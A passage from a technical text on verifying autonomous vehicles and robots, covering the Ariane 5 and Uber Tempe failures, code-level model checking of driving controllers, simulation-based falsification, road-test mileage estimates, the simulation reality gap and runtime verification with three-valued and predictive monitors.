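The requirements were also at fault. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because the designers had random hardware faults in mind, which a backup can cover. The backup ran identical software and had already failed in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. Both units shut down as specified, and the main computer then read the primary unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

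Testing, as well as model checking, could have found this fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed it. Engineers had planned to include the real units in full flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

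On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
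|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
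| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was walking across the road. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

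That assumption does not explain the crash by itself. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could still have used her movement to predict a path across the road, but it never classified her as one. The car therefore met a road user its designers had not planned for, and it also acted on false information about her.

Suppose engineers had proved that the car never plans to drive into the predicted path of another object. The car could have followed this rule while driving towards the woman, because until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the car's path.

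The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After the delay it still did not brake hard, because the designers allowed hard braking only when it could prevent the collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

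A model checker could have confirmed that the program followed this braking design exactly, but it could not have supplied the missing requirement to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber changed the design after the crash. Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking in automated mode, so Volvo, which built the car, later simulated how that braking would have responded. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

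Uber's braking design relied on an attentive human operator taking over in an emergency, which is also an assumption about the world outside the software. The operator looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

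## Tests, simulation and code analysis during development

Once engineers have working code, they can look for faults that a model of the design may leave out, such as the number overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. The model may also leave out timing faults. In their platoon proof, Kamali and colleagues assumed that the agents' computing takes no significant time, but on a real computer a decision that usually takes 50 milliseconds might take 500 when other programs are busy. Two programs can also work correctly on their own but fail together, for example if one sends a distance in metres and the other reads it as feet.

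The available methods trade coverage against realism. Code analysis can cover every input, but usually only of a small program. Simulation runs most of the driving software, and track and road tests run the whole car, but they cover far fewer situations.

### Checking a controller's code in every safe state

CBMC is a model checker for C and C++ programs. It unrolls the program's loops up to a fixed limit and translates the result into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input makes the program break a given condition. A solver then looks for a solution.

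Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, applied CBMC to code for cruise control and lane keeping. The cruise control had to stay at least 5 metres and 0.8 seconds behind the car in front, however long the drive lasted. Checking a long drive step by step would take far too long, so they first calculated a safe set, which contains every combination of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them from which the car behind can keep its distance forever. CBMC then only has to check that, from any state in the set, the controller's command leads to a state in the set after a single step of 0.2 seconds. If it always does, a car that starts in the set never leaves it.

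For example, suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind a car at 20 m/s that starts to brake at 2 m/s². If the car brakes at its maximum of 4 m/s², the time gap shrinks to about 0.83 seconds and then recovers, so this state is in the safe set. If the controller instead brakes at only 2 m/s² for the first step, the gap falls to 34 metres, but at the new speeds the car would need about 35.2 metres to stay within the limit, even with full braking from then on. CBMC would report the original state as a counterexample, although no collision has happened and the car is still seconds away from breaking the limit.

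| Controller | Lines of code | Result | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, proportional | 10 | Unsafe | 3.0 |
| Cruise control, non-linear | 15 | Unsafe | 5.1 |
| Cruise control, model-predictive | 5,521 | Safe | 6.1 |
| Cruise control, neural network | 1,672 | Unsafe | 21.4 |
| Lane keeping, proportional-integral | 8 | Unsafe | 2.5 |
| Lane keeping, geometric | 12 | Unsafe | 4.9 |
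| Lane keeping, model-predictive | 1,521 | Safe | 7.8 |

The unsafe cruise controllers all braked too little when the car in front slowed down and the time gap was already short. The two controllers that passed are by far the longest of the conventional ones. They plan several steps ahead using the same motion model and limits that the check uses, which probably explains much of their success. Some failures were easy to fix. For example, the geometric lane-keeping controller passed once Nenchev and colleagues raised one tuning parameter from 2 to 4.

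The neural network was harder to check, even though it had only one hidden layer of 30 neurons and was far smaller than Waymo's driving models. CBMC alone reached its one-hour limit without a result. The team therefore used CBMC to check the surrounding code with a three-neuron network in place of the real one, and checked the real network with Marabou, a dedicated verifier for neural networks, in about a minute.

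A "safe" result still depends on the environment model, which here assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop. The model also assumes that the measured speeds and gap are correct, and the team checked only one combination of driver settings.

Industrial code can be much harder to check. Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020), in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, tried open-source checkers on C code generated from controller designs, and none could settle more than 20% of the requirements. A simple extension of CBMC settled 63%, and a commercial tool settled 80%.

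Developers can check a large program in pieces. *Model checking AUTOSAR components with CBMC* (2021) describes isolating one component of a car's software and replacing the surrounding components with stubs, placeholder functions that can return any value. Like an unstructured environment model, the stubs cover whatever the real components might send, but they can also lead the checker to report errors that the real components would never trigger.

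### Sending invalid messages

Robustness testing checks how software responds to inputs that should never arrive. A team at Carnegie Mellon University recorded the messages a robot's components exchange in normal operation, altered individual values and replayed the recordings. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) describes the results for nine systems, including an unmanned ground vehicle, a drone and a warehouse robot.

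Robustness tests traditionally look for software crashes. The team also checked safety properties, such as a speed limit or a maximum time between messages. In the ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs were found only by checking these properties. The software kept running while the vehicle broke a safety rule, so a tester looking only for crashes would have missed them. The ground vehicle was also the only one of the five proprietary systems whose developers supplied a concrete safety specification. Testers had less to check the other four against, which may partly explain their lower bug counts.

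Several systems broke their speed limits after receiving a negative speed or "not a number", a special value that programs use for undefined results. Zizyte and colleagues suspect that the programmers' checks were too simple. A check that rejects only speeds above a limit of 5 accepts −20, although the robot would then reverse at four times the limit. It also accepts "not a number", because a program never treats that value as greater than the limit. The drone software could exceed its limit with valid inputs too, because it limited forward and sideways speed separately. With a limit of 5 m/s in each direction, the actual speed can reach about 7 m/s.

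Timing checks were also productive. In the ground vehicle, unusually long pauses between messages led the team to potential infinite loops in the code.

An altered message only matters if something can produce it in practice, such as a broken sensor, a network fault or an error in another program. Developers may dismiss such bugs as unrealistic. In one case the team reported that a robot's arm could hit its own body, but the developers didn't fix the bug, and the robot later damaged the tool on its arm beyond repair.

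### Simulated scenarios and the search for failures

To test a car's decisions in traffic, engineers define a scenario and let a simulator vary the details. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes Scenic, a language for this purpose. In one scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and then continues. Each test draws one value from each range.

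Their tool VerifAI runs these tests and can use the results to choose the next ones in a search for a scenario where the car breaks a property, which is called falsification. To guide the search, VerifAI measures how close each run came to breaking the property. A pass or fail result would give little guidance, because a car that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres and one that misses by ten metres both pass.

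Suppose the car must always stay more than 2 metres from a pedestrian. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the score of a run is its smallest margin:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2)

A run scores 4 if the car gets no closer than 6 metres, 0.5 if the closest distance is 2.5 metres, and −0.6 if it is 1.4 metres, which means the car has broken the property. If a longer hesitation by the pedestrian lowers the score from 4 to 0.5, the search tries even longer ones.

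The score extends to more complicated properties. For "eventually", it uses the maximum over time instead of the minimum, because the condition only has to hold once. For two conditions joined by "and", it takes the lower of their scores, and for "or" the higher. Engineers have to choose units carefully, because a rule about both distance and speed compares metres with metres per second, and a poor scale can make the search ignore one of them. The search can also get stuck near a mildly dangerous scenario when a very different one would cause a crash.

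In the pedestrian scenario, VerifAI simulated over 1,000 tests of real driving software and found several dozen violations. The team then picked clearly safe, clearly unsafe and borderline tests and repeated them on a track with a real car and a robotic dummy. Several track runs were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy.

The engineers chose a difficult situation on purpose, and the simulation does not show how often it occurs on real roads, so these results do not mean that the car would endanger a few percent of the pedestrians it meets. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, makes this point about any test campaign designed to expose failures. To estimate a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs.

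### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Driving on ordinary roads avoids that problem because situations come up as often as they do in normal traffic. But fatal crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers.

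In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven, a rate of F = 0.0000000109 per mile. A car with exactly this rate would drive n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the car is no worse, this probability must fall to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

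Road testing works better for common events. By the same method, a fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show the same for reported crashes. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles, but mostly in service, so that record could not have informed the decision to release the cars.

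The human benchmark is debatable because it includes every type of road and vehicle, even motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times higher. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and increase the miles needed.

### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). If a company replaces the driving software after 200 million miles without a death, those miles are evidence about the old version. The new version is probably better, but one bad edit could make it brake late for pedestrians, and the earlier record would not show this.

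Frequent software updates make this a serious limit. The fleet of a hundred cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company updated its software monthly and counted only the current version's miles, it could show at most that the car crashes no more often than human drivers do, and only if that version had no crashes. Those miles would be too few to show anything useful about deaths.

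Discarding all earlier evidence after a software change is usually too strict, because a change to the parking software is unlikely to affect driving on motorways. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues calls for methods that identify which earlier results a change affects. Code-level verification makes this easier. When engineers update only the cruise control, Nenchev and colleagues would re-check the cruise control and its interaction with lane keeping, which takes minutes. Earlier results may also not hold when unchanged software is moved to another car, since the brakes and steering respond differently. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025) uses CBMC to check whether two cruise controllers stay safe across three vehicle configurations.

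### Failures that exist only in simulation, or only outside it

Simulated miles are cheap, and engineers can repeat them after every update, but a simulated car may fail tests that the real car would pass, or pass tests that it would fail. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured both errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They ran the same tests in four ways: entirely in simulation, with the model car receiving simulated sensor data, with the model car receiving real sensor data to which software had added virtual objects, and entirely in the real world.

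They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other detected obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and then planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Driving system and track | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data | Reality |
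|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the difficult track, the camera network failed only on simulated images, which looked quite different from the real images it was trained on. An engineer relying on the simulator would have tried to repair a system that worked. In the unfamiliar room, the network failed on real images but not on simulated ones, probably because the simulator did not reproduce the change in visual surroundings that caused the failure.

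The lidar system passed every simulated run and failed half of the real ones. To find the cause, the team bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, so the fault was in perception. The simulation had missed it because the simulated sensor performed better than the real one.

The simulator also got the car's motion wrong. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. These errors affected the car's path less than expected. When the planner received exact obstacle positions, the simulated path stayed within about 25 centimetres of the real one, presumably because the controller kept correcting the car's course.

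The experiment used a toy-sized car, only three to eight runs per condition, and a simulator whose images were not fully realistic. The team expects similar problems with full-size cars, though not necessarily to the same degree. Results were more favourable in the pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues. The real car's path often differed significantly from the simulated one, but the simulator was broadly right about which tests were dangerous.

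How realistic a simulator has to be depends on what engineers use it for. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. Some researchers run each test in several simulators to filter out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This is a sensible way to filter failures, but it does not catch false passes, since three simulators with perfect sensors would all have passed the lidar system.

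Research on this problem still rarely traces an error through to its consequences. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, only three measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes together. Developers can therefore make a simulator's images more realistic without knowing whether its test results have improved.

### What tests add to a proof, and what they miss

A proof about the planner's decisions would not have revealed the lidar system's failure, because the planner worked but the real sensor detected obstacles too late. Tests can reveal such failures even if nobody has written down the assumption that the sensor is fast enough.

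However, tests cover a tiny part of what can happen. A scenario with ten details, each with ten possible values, has ten billion variants. If each lasts one minute, a thousand computers running at ten times real speed would need almost two years to simulate them all. Falsification can find a failure much sooner, but it still tries only a sample of the variants.

Running more tests also doesn't help with situations that the scenarios leave out. If Uber's engineers had simulated pedestrians only at crosswalks, they could have completed a million successful runs without learning how the car would respond to a woman crossing elsewhere. Extensive testing missed the sharp-turn fault in the driverless van Alice. Thousands of tests can all pass because they share one mistaken assumption about the sensors or the other drivers.

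## Runtime verification: what can be learned from one run

A runtime monitor can check how the car responds when a pedestrian crosses where no engineer expected one, provided someone has written a property that applies. For some properties, however, no finite run can show whether the car satisfies them.

### From a property to a monitor

*Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (Rucco, Tesei and Merelli, 2019) divides runtime verification into three steps. Engineers generate a monitor from a property, instrument the system to produce the relevant events, and run the monitor on those events.

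Software can do the first step. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives a method that works for any formula of linear temporal logic. For example, the property might be that a robotaxi does not move until its doors are shut.

- The software builds an automaton for the property and another for its negation. An automaton here is a state graph that reads a trace one event at a time. The property's automaton accepts every infinite run that satisfies the property, and the negation's automaton accepts every infinite run that breaks it.
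- In each automaton, the software marks the states from which some continuation still leads to acceptance.
- It joins the two into one machine that follows both at once. If the trace leaves the property's automaton without a marked state, nothing that happens later can satisfy the property, so the verdict is "broken". If it leaves the negation's automaton without one, nothing can break the property any more, so the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".
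- It merges states that behave identically, which gives the smallest possible monitor.

The monitor for the doors has three states. It starts in "undecided" and stays there while the car stands still with a door open. It moves to "satisfied" if the doors shut, or to "broken" if the car moves with a door open. It never leaves either of those states, so monitoring can stop once it reaches one. The monitor stores only its current state, however long the trace becomes.

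Instrumentation takes more engineering. If the vehicle's components already exchange the necessary messages over a shared data bus, the monitor can read them there. Schirmer (2025) regards this as the ideal case in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis based on work with drones. Otherwise, engineers have to add code that publishes the missing signals. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) note in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* that tools can insert such code systematically throughout a program, but that it may interfere with what the program does. Existing logs avoid this risk but may lack the events needed to check the property.

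Engineers also have to decide where the monitor runs. A monitor on the vehicle's main computer shares a clock with the other programs and can read internal data such as processor load, but one crash could stop both the monitor and the driving software. Running the monitor on a separate computer prevents a crash on one computer from stopping the software on the other, but the monitor then has access to less data and needs its clock synchronised with the main computer's.

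### During the run or afterwards

A program can check the same property while the vehicle drives and afterwards in its log. During the run, the monitor has to process events in the order they arrive, with limited memory and in time for a warning to be useful. Afterwards, a program can go through the whole trace as often as necessary, forwards or backwards.

Schirmer uses this freedom to analyse a drone's landings on a ship. One program matches each stretch of the flight to a part of the landing procedure and identifies which part violated the specification. Another calculates the smallest change to the recorded flight that would have satisfied the specification, which gives developers an idea of what to fix.

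Engineers can also check old logs against properties written after the run. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, they could write the property "no object changes class more than three times in three seconds" and search the logs of every earlier drive for violations. This works only if the car recorded the data needed to check the property. Luckcuck describes a proposal for an "ethical black box" that stores an autonomous system's sensor inputs and internal state, so that investigators can check its decisions after a failure.

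### Satisfied, broken or undecided

Let α be the trace so far and P the set of runs that have the property. Bauer and colleagues define the verdict by considering every infinite continuation β:

- Satisfied: αβ ∈ P for every β
- Broken: αβ ∉ P for every β
- Undecided: αβ ∈ P for some β, and αβ ∉ P for others

They argue that having only two verdicts, "true" and "false", would be misleading. While the robotaxi stands with a door open, the monitor would have to report one of them, although the next event could prove that verdict wrong.

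Three properties of a car on a motorway show how the verdicts can differ. Here, "exit" means the car leaves the lane to which a closure sign applies.

□¬(in closed lane)

◇(at destination)

□(closure sign → ◇exit)

The table follows one journey. Its last column adds a deadline of ten seconds to the rule about signs.

| Time | Event | Never enter a closed lane | Reach the destination | Exit eventually after each sign | Exit within 10 s of each sign |
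|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | Passes a closure sign | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 67 s | Leaves the lane | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 200 s | Passes another closure sign | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Just after 210 s | Is still in the lane | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Broken |
| 214 s | Enters the closed section | Broken | Undecided | Undecided | Broken |
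| 220 s | Leaves the lane | Broken | Undecided | Undecided | Broken |
| 900 s | Arrives | Broken | Satisfied | Undecided | Broken |

A monitor can show that the car has violated "never enter a closed lane", but it can never show that the car has satisfied it. After a thousand miles without a violation, the verdict is still "undecided", because the car could enter a closed lane in the next minute. The car permanently satisfies "reach the destination" when it arrives, but a monitor can never show that the car has violated it, because even a car in a ditch could be repaired and drive on.

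A monitor can never decide whether the car satisfies the rule that an exit eventually follows each sign. Just after 210 seconds, the car could still leave the lane. At 220 seconds, an exit has followed both signs, but the car could pass another sign and never exit. Every possible trace can continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it.

With the deadline, a monitor can report a violation as soon as ten seconds have passed without an exit, though it still can't report that the car will obey every future sign. In the table, the deadline also produces a warning about four seconds before the car enters the closed section. A shorter deadline would give an earlier warning but could raise alarms about cars that were going to change lane in time.

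The verdicts change if the journey counts as the whole run. Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, considers this reading the most appropriate for log files, since no more events will follow. By the time the car arrives, an exit has followed both signs, so the completed log satisfies the rule that has no deadline.

### Properties that no monitor can decide

The rule about signs is not unusual. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer et al., journal version) generated monitors for 97 formulas that other researchers had collected from real specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always answered "undecided", however the system behaved. Engineers should check for this before installing a monitor in a car. The other 54 monitors were small. In theory a monitor's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but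 these had roughly as many states as their formulas had symbols.

Bauer and colleagues argue that monitoring is useful for more than safety properties. For example, "reach the destination" is a liveness property, and a monitor can confirm it when the car arrives. They also give a formula that is neither a safety property nor one whose satisfaction a monitor can always confirm, yet a verdict remains possible at every point in a run. A rule of this form could require a robotaxi that has been in a collision either to stay stopped for ever, or to only stand or crawl until a remote operator clears it to drive on. The monitor can report that the rule is satisfied once clearance arrives, or that it is broken if the car drives at speed before then. A car that crawls for ever without clearance also breaks the rule, and one that stands still for ever obeys it, but the monitor's verdict stays "undecided"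 throughout both runs.

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes replacing the endless "undecided" with a guess and a confidence score. The method treats the system as a Markov chain, a state graph in which every step has a fixed probability. The monitor uses the trace so far to build the chain most likely to have produced it, which contains only the states and steps that have occurred. Fischer proves that a continuation in this chain satisfies the property with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor reports "violated" or "satisfied" accordingly. The confidence score compares how well this chain explains the trace with how well the best chain giving the opposite answer explains it.

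For example, suppose every possible step has a probability of at least 1%. If a certain state has a step that would change the answer, the chance that the car leaves that state 500 times without taking it is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Fischer shows that the guess eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without limit. Traffic fits the assumptions poorly, because its probabilities change with the weather and the time of day, and nobody knows the smallest one.

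### One real run against every modelled run

In the notation from the design-time proofs, a model checker establishes M ⊆ P, which means that every run of the model has the property. A monitor checks whether r ∈ P for one run r of the real vehicle, so it does not assume that the model covers everything the vehicle and the road can do. If the brakes are weaker than the designers thought, the effect is part of r, and the monitor can detect it if the instruments record it. A poorly chosen property is as much of a problem for monitoring as for model checking.

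Monitoring takes far less computation than model checking because a monitor makes only one small update for each event. It can also work on a component whose supplier does not share the code, because it needs only the component's inputs and outputs.

A violation is more informative than a success. If one run breaks a property, we know that not every run satisfies it, which is what model checking is meant to determine. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that this holds for properties in linear temporal logic, but that a satisfied run leaves open what future runs will do. If a monitor reports a violation of a property that a model checker has already proved, either the monitor or its data is wrong, or the run lies outside the model. In the second case, there is a fault in the model as well as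 in the car's behaviour.

These differences make it natural to divide the work between model checking and runtime monitoring. The position paper *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014) calls for a single technology that would let developers choose how much to check in advance and how much to leave to monitors.

### Missing, wrong and late data

A monitor reads a trace, which can differ from what happened on the road. If the camera misses a closure sign, the sign never appears in the trace, and the car can drive into the closed lane without the monitor detecting a violation of the rule about signs. A monitor that relies on the agent's perception software will inherit that software's errors. Independent sensors help. In a drone's landing system, Schirmer used a monitor to compare a learned object detector with a simpler lidar-based detector, which reduced the number of false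 detections.

Wrong readings can also cause false alarms. Suppose the lane detector takes ten readings a second and wrongly reports "in closed lane" once in a million readings. The monitor will raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving, and because its "broken" verdict is final, someone has to reset the monitor each time. Engineers could require three such readings in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. This would delay genuine alarms by 0.2 seconds, and it would prevent fewer false alarms than if errors were independent, because glare or mud tends to spoil many readings in succession.

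Message delays create a different kind of uncertainty, and *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) defines verdicts that allow for it. Suppose each message takes between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds to reach the monitor. If the exit message arrives 10.1 seconds after the sign message, the true gap was between 9.9 and 10.3 seconds. The car may or may not have met its ten-second deadline, and no later message will show which. If no exit message arrives, the monitor must wait until 10.2 seconds after the sign message arrived before it can safely report a violation.

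The monitor can also be wrong. Software can be proven to translate a specification into code correctly, but this doesn't help if the specification contains a mistake. For example, a monitor with the same formula as the robots' faulty speed checks would not have reported a robot that reversed too fast. Schirmer built a tool that proves facts about monitor specifications, and it found critical bugs in existing aviation specifications that nobody had noticed.

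Some requirements, such as "the car brakes equally early for pedestrians in light and dark clothing", compare several runs, so no single trace can violate them. Researchers call these requirements hyperproperties, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) explains that a violation generally involves a set of traces. Two logged encounters could reveal unequal braking, although encounters on real roads rarely differ in clothing alone.

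Requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that…" are even harder to monitor, because a second run that has not yet been observed may appear later or never. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) notes that monitors generally cannot decide such requirements without further knowledge of the system.

### Reaching a verdict sooner

Even with perfect data, a monitor for "never enter a closed lane" reports a violation only once the car is in the lane. This is partly because a verdict must hold for every continuation of the run, including physically impossible ones. Leucker proposes considering only the continuations that a model of the system allows.

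Suppose the car turns onto a one-way road from which no route leads to its destination. An ordinary monitor for "reach the destination" still reports "undecided". A monitor that uses a road map as its model reports "broken", because no continuation the map allows reaches the destination. That verdict could be wrong if the map lacks, for example, a newly opened junction.

The choice of model determines how close the method comes to model checking. A model that allows every sequence of events gives ordinary runtime verification. If the model is instead the exact program, the monitor must work out before the car moves whether every run of the program satisfies the property, which is the model checking problem and takes as much computation. Leucker suggests using an abstraction between these extremes that allows every run of the program and some extra ones. Engineers can add detail to the abstraction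 to get earlier verdicts, or remove detail to reduce computation.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this approach on a rover that inspects five points in a simulated nuclear store. After a high radiation reading, the rover must return to the entrance and abort the mission. For each event, the software first checks whether the rover's design model allows it. If not, the software rejects the trace, because predictions from the model no longer apply. Otherwise, a predictive monitor bases its verdict on the continuations that the model still allows. The table shows how many events before the outcome became explicit in the trace the monitor reached its verdict.

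| Run | Property | Verdict | Events gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mission | Complete the mission | Satisfied | 0 |
| Normal mission | Visit all five points | Satisfied | 8 |
| High radiation, then abort | Complete the mission | Broken | 2 |
| High radiation, then abort | Every high reading eventually leads to an abort | Satisfied | 1 |

The rule about high readings has the same form as the rule about closure signs, which an ordinary monitor can never decide. With the model, a monitor can decide the rule about high readings, because every mission the model allows after a high reading ends with an abort. It can also report that "complete the mission" is broken while the rover is still on its way back, which could give an operator time to change the plan.

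The gains are modest and depend on how much of the future is already fixed. In artificial models where one event determined the next twenty, the monitor gained 21 events. A car would probably gain less, because other drivers can intervene at any moment and so far less of the future is fixed.

Computation time is a more immediate obstacle. On the rover, the software took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. In stress tests on densely connected models, the time per event rose from about 8 milliseconds with 50 states to about 66 with 100 and over 700 with 200. Preparing the largest monitor took six and a half minutes. The 200-state monitor could not keep up with a car that produced ten events a second, and 200 states is small compared with the thousands that the model checker explored for the cruise control. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their current implementation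 and suggest replacing the predictive part with a faster one.

Monitors can also use physical calculations to give advance warning. Schirmer's monitor for keeping a drone inside a permitted area uses the drone's current state to calculate how soon it could cross the boundary.

Driving software often predicts several possible trajectories before it chooses one, and a monitor can check these too. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) splits each rule into a condition on the past and a requirement on the future. For the closure signs, the condition could be "the car has passed a sign and has not left the lane since", and the requirement "the car leaves the lane before the closed section". Whenever the recorded trace meets the condition, the monitor tests every predicted trajectory against the requirement and discards those that fail. The planner then chooses from the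 rest, so the check can prevent a violation rather than only report it.

Ulus describes the framework without testing it on a vehicle, but it looks fast enough for simple rules. The underlying monitors take tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. At 100 nanoseconds, checking one rule on 1,000 trajectories of 300 states each would take about 30 milliseconds. Ten rules would take 0.3 seconds, which is too slow for many driving decisions unless the monitors share work or run in parallel. The trajectories are also only predictions, so if the car skids or another driver pulls out, the real run may break a rule that every predicted trajectory satisfied.

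## Checking a proof's assumptions while the vehicle drives

A structured environment model reduces the computation needed for a proof, but the proof then covers only the drivers and roads that fit the model. Engineers cannot show before release that every driver will fit it, but they can check during a drive whether the current driver does. Ferrando and colleagues use one description of the environment for both the proof and the check. Before deployment, the description limits the combinations of inputs that the model checker tries. During the drive, a monitor generated from the same description reports any event that violates it.

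In the earlier notation, the model checker proves M ⊆ P, and the monitor checks whether the current run r is still in M. As long as it is, r also has the property, so the property itself does not need to be monitored. This is useful for properties that no monitor can decide, such as the cruise control property that a car which stops believing it is safe will eventually brake or regain that belief. The proof assumes that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. That assumption is a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as it happens.

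Predictive monitors depend on their model in the same way. Monitoring whose verdicts hold only under stated assumptions is called assumption-based runtime verification.

### A language for assumptions

Engineers write the description in a small language called EAASL. They name the agent, list the facts it can receive and the actions it can take, and then add constraints in sentences close to ordinary English. The language has three kinds of constraint:

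- A "when" constraint ties one fact to another for as long as the first is true. When the car believes the driver is accelerating, it believes it is safe.
- A "before" constraint fixes an order. The car believes the driver is accelerating at some point before it first believes it is at the speed limit.
- A "cause" constraint gives an action an effect. If a rover opens its mast, it then believes the mast is open.

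To build the environment model, software lists all sixteen combinations of the cruise control's four facts and deletes those that break a constraint. The "when" constraint above removes the four combinations in which the driver accelerates while it is unsafe. Until the driver first accelerates, the "before" constraint also removes every combination in which the car is at the speed limit, so only six remain at the start of a run.

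Applying both constraints reduced the number of states the model checker explored from 7,378 to 2,947 and cut its running time by a little over 60%, from 12 minutes and 7 seconds to 4 minutes and 33 seconds.

To build the monitor, the software uses a trace expression, a formula that describes a set of permitted traces. A trace expression can require one event to follow another, offer a choice, let two sequences interleave in any order, or require a trace to satisfy two expressions at once. After each event, it turns into a new expression that describes what may happen next. For the "when" constraint, this gives a monitor with three states:

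| Current state | Changes the monitor accepts | Change it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not accelerating | It becomes safe | The driver starts to accelerate |
| Safe, driver not accelerating | It becomes unsafe, or the driver starts to accelerate | None |
| Safe, driver accelerating | The driver stops accelerating | It becomes unsafe |

The last row covers a driver who was already accelerating when the road became unsafe. It also makes message order matter. When the car in front brakes at the same moment as the driver lifts off the accelerator, the monitor raises an alarm only if the "unsafe" message arrives before the pedal message.

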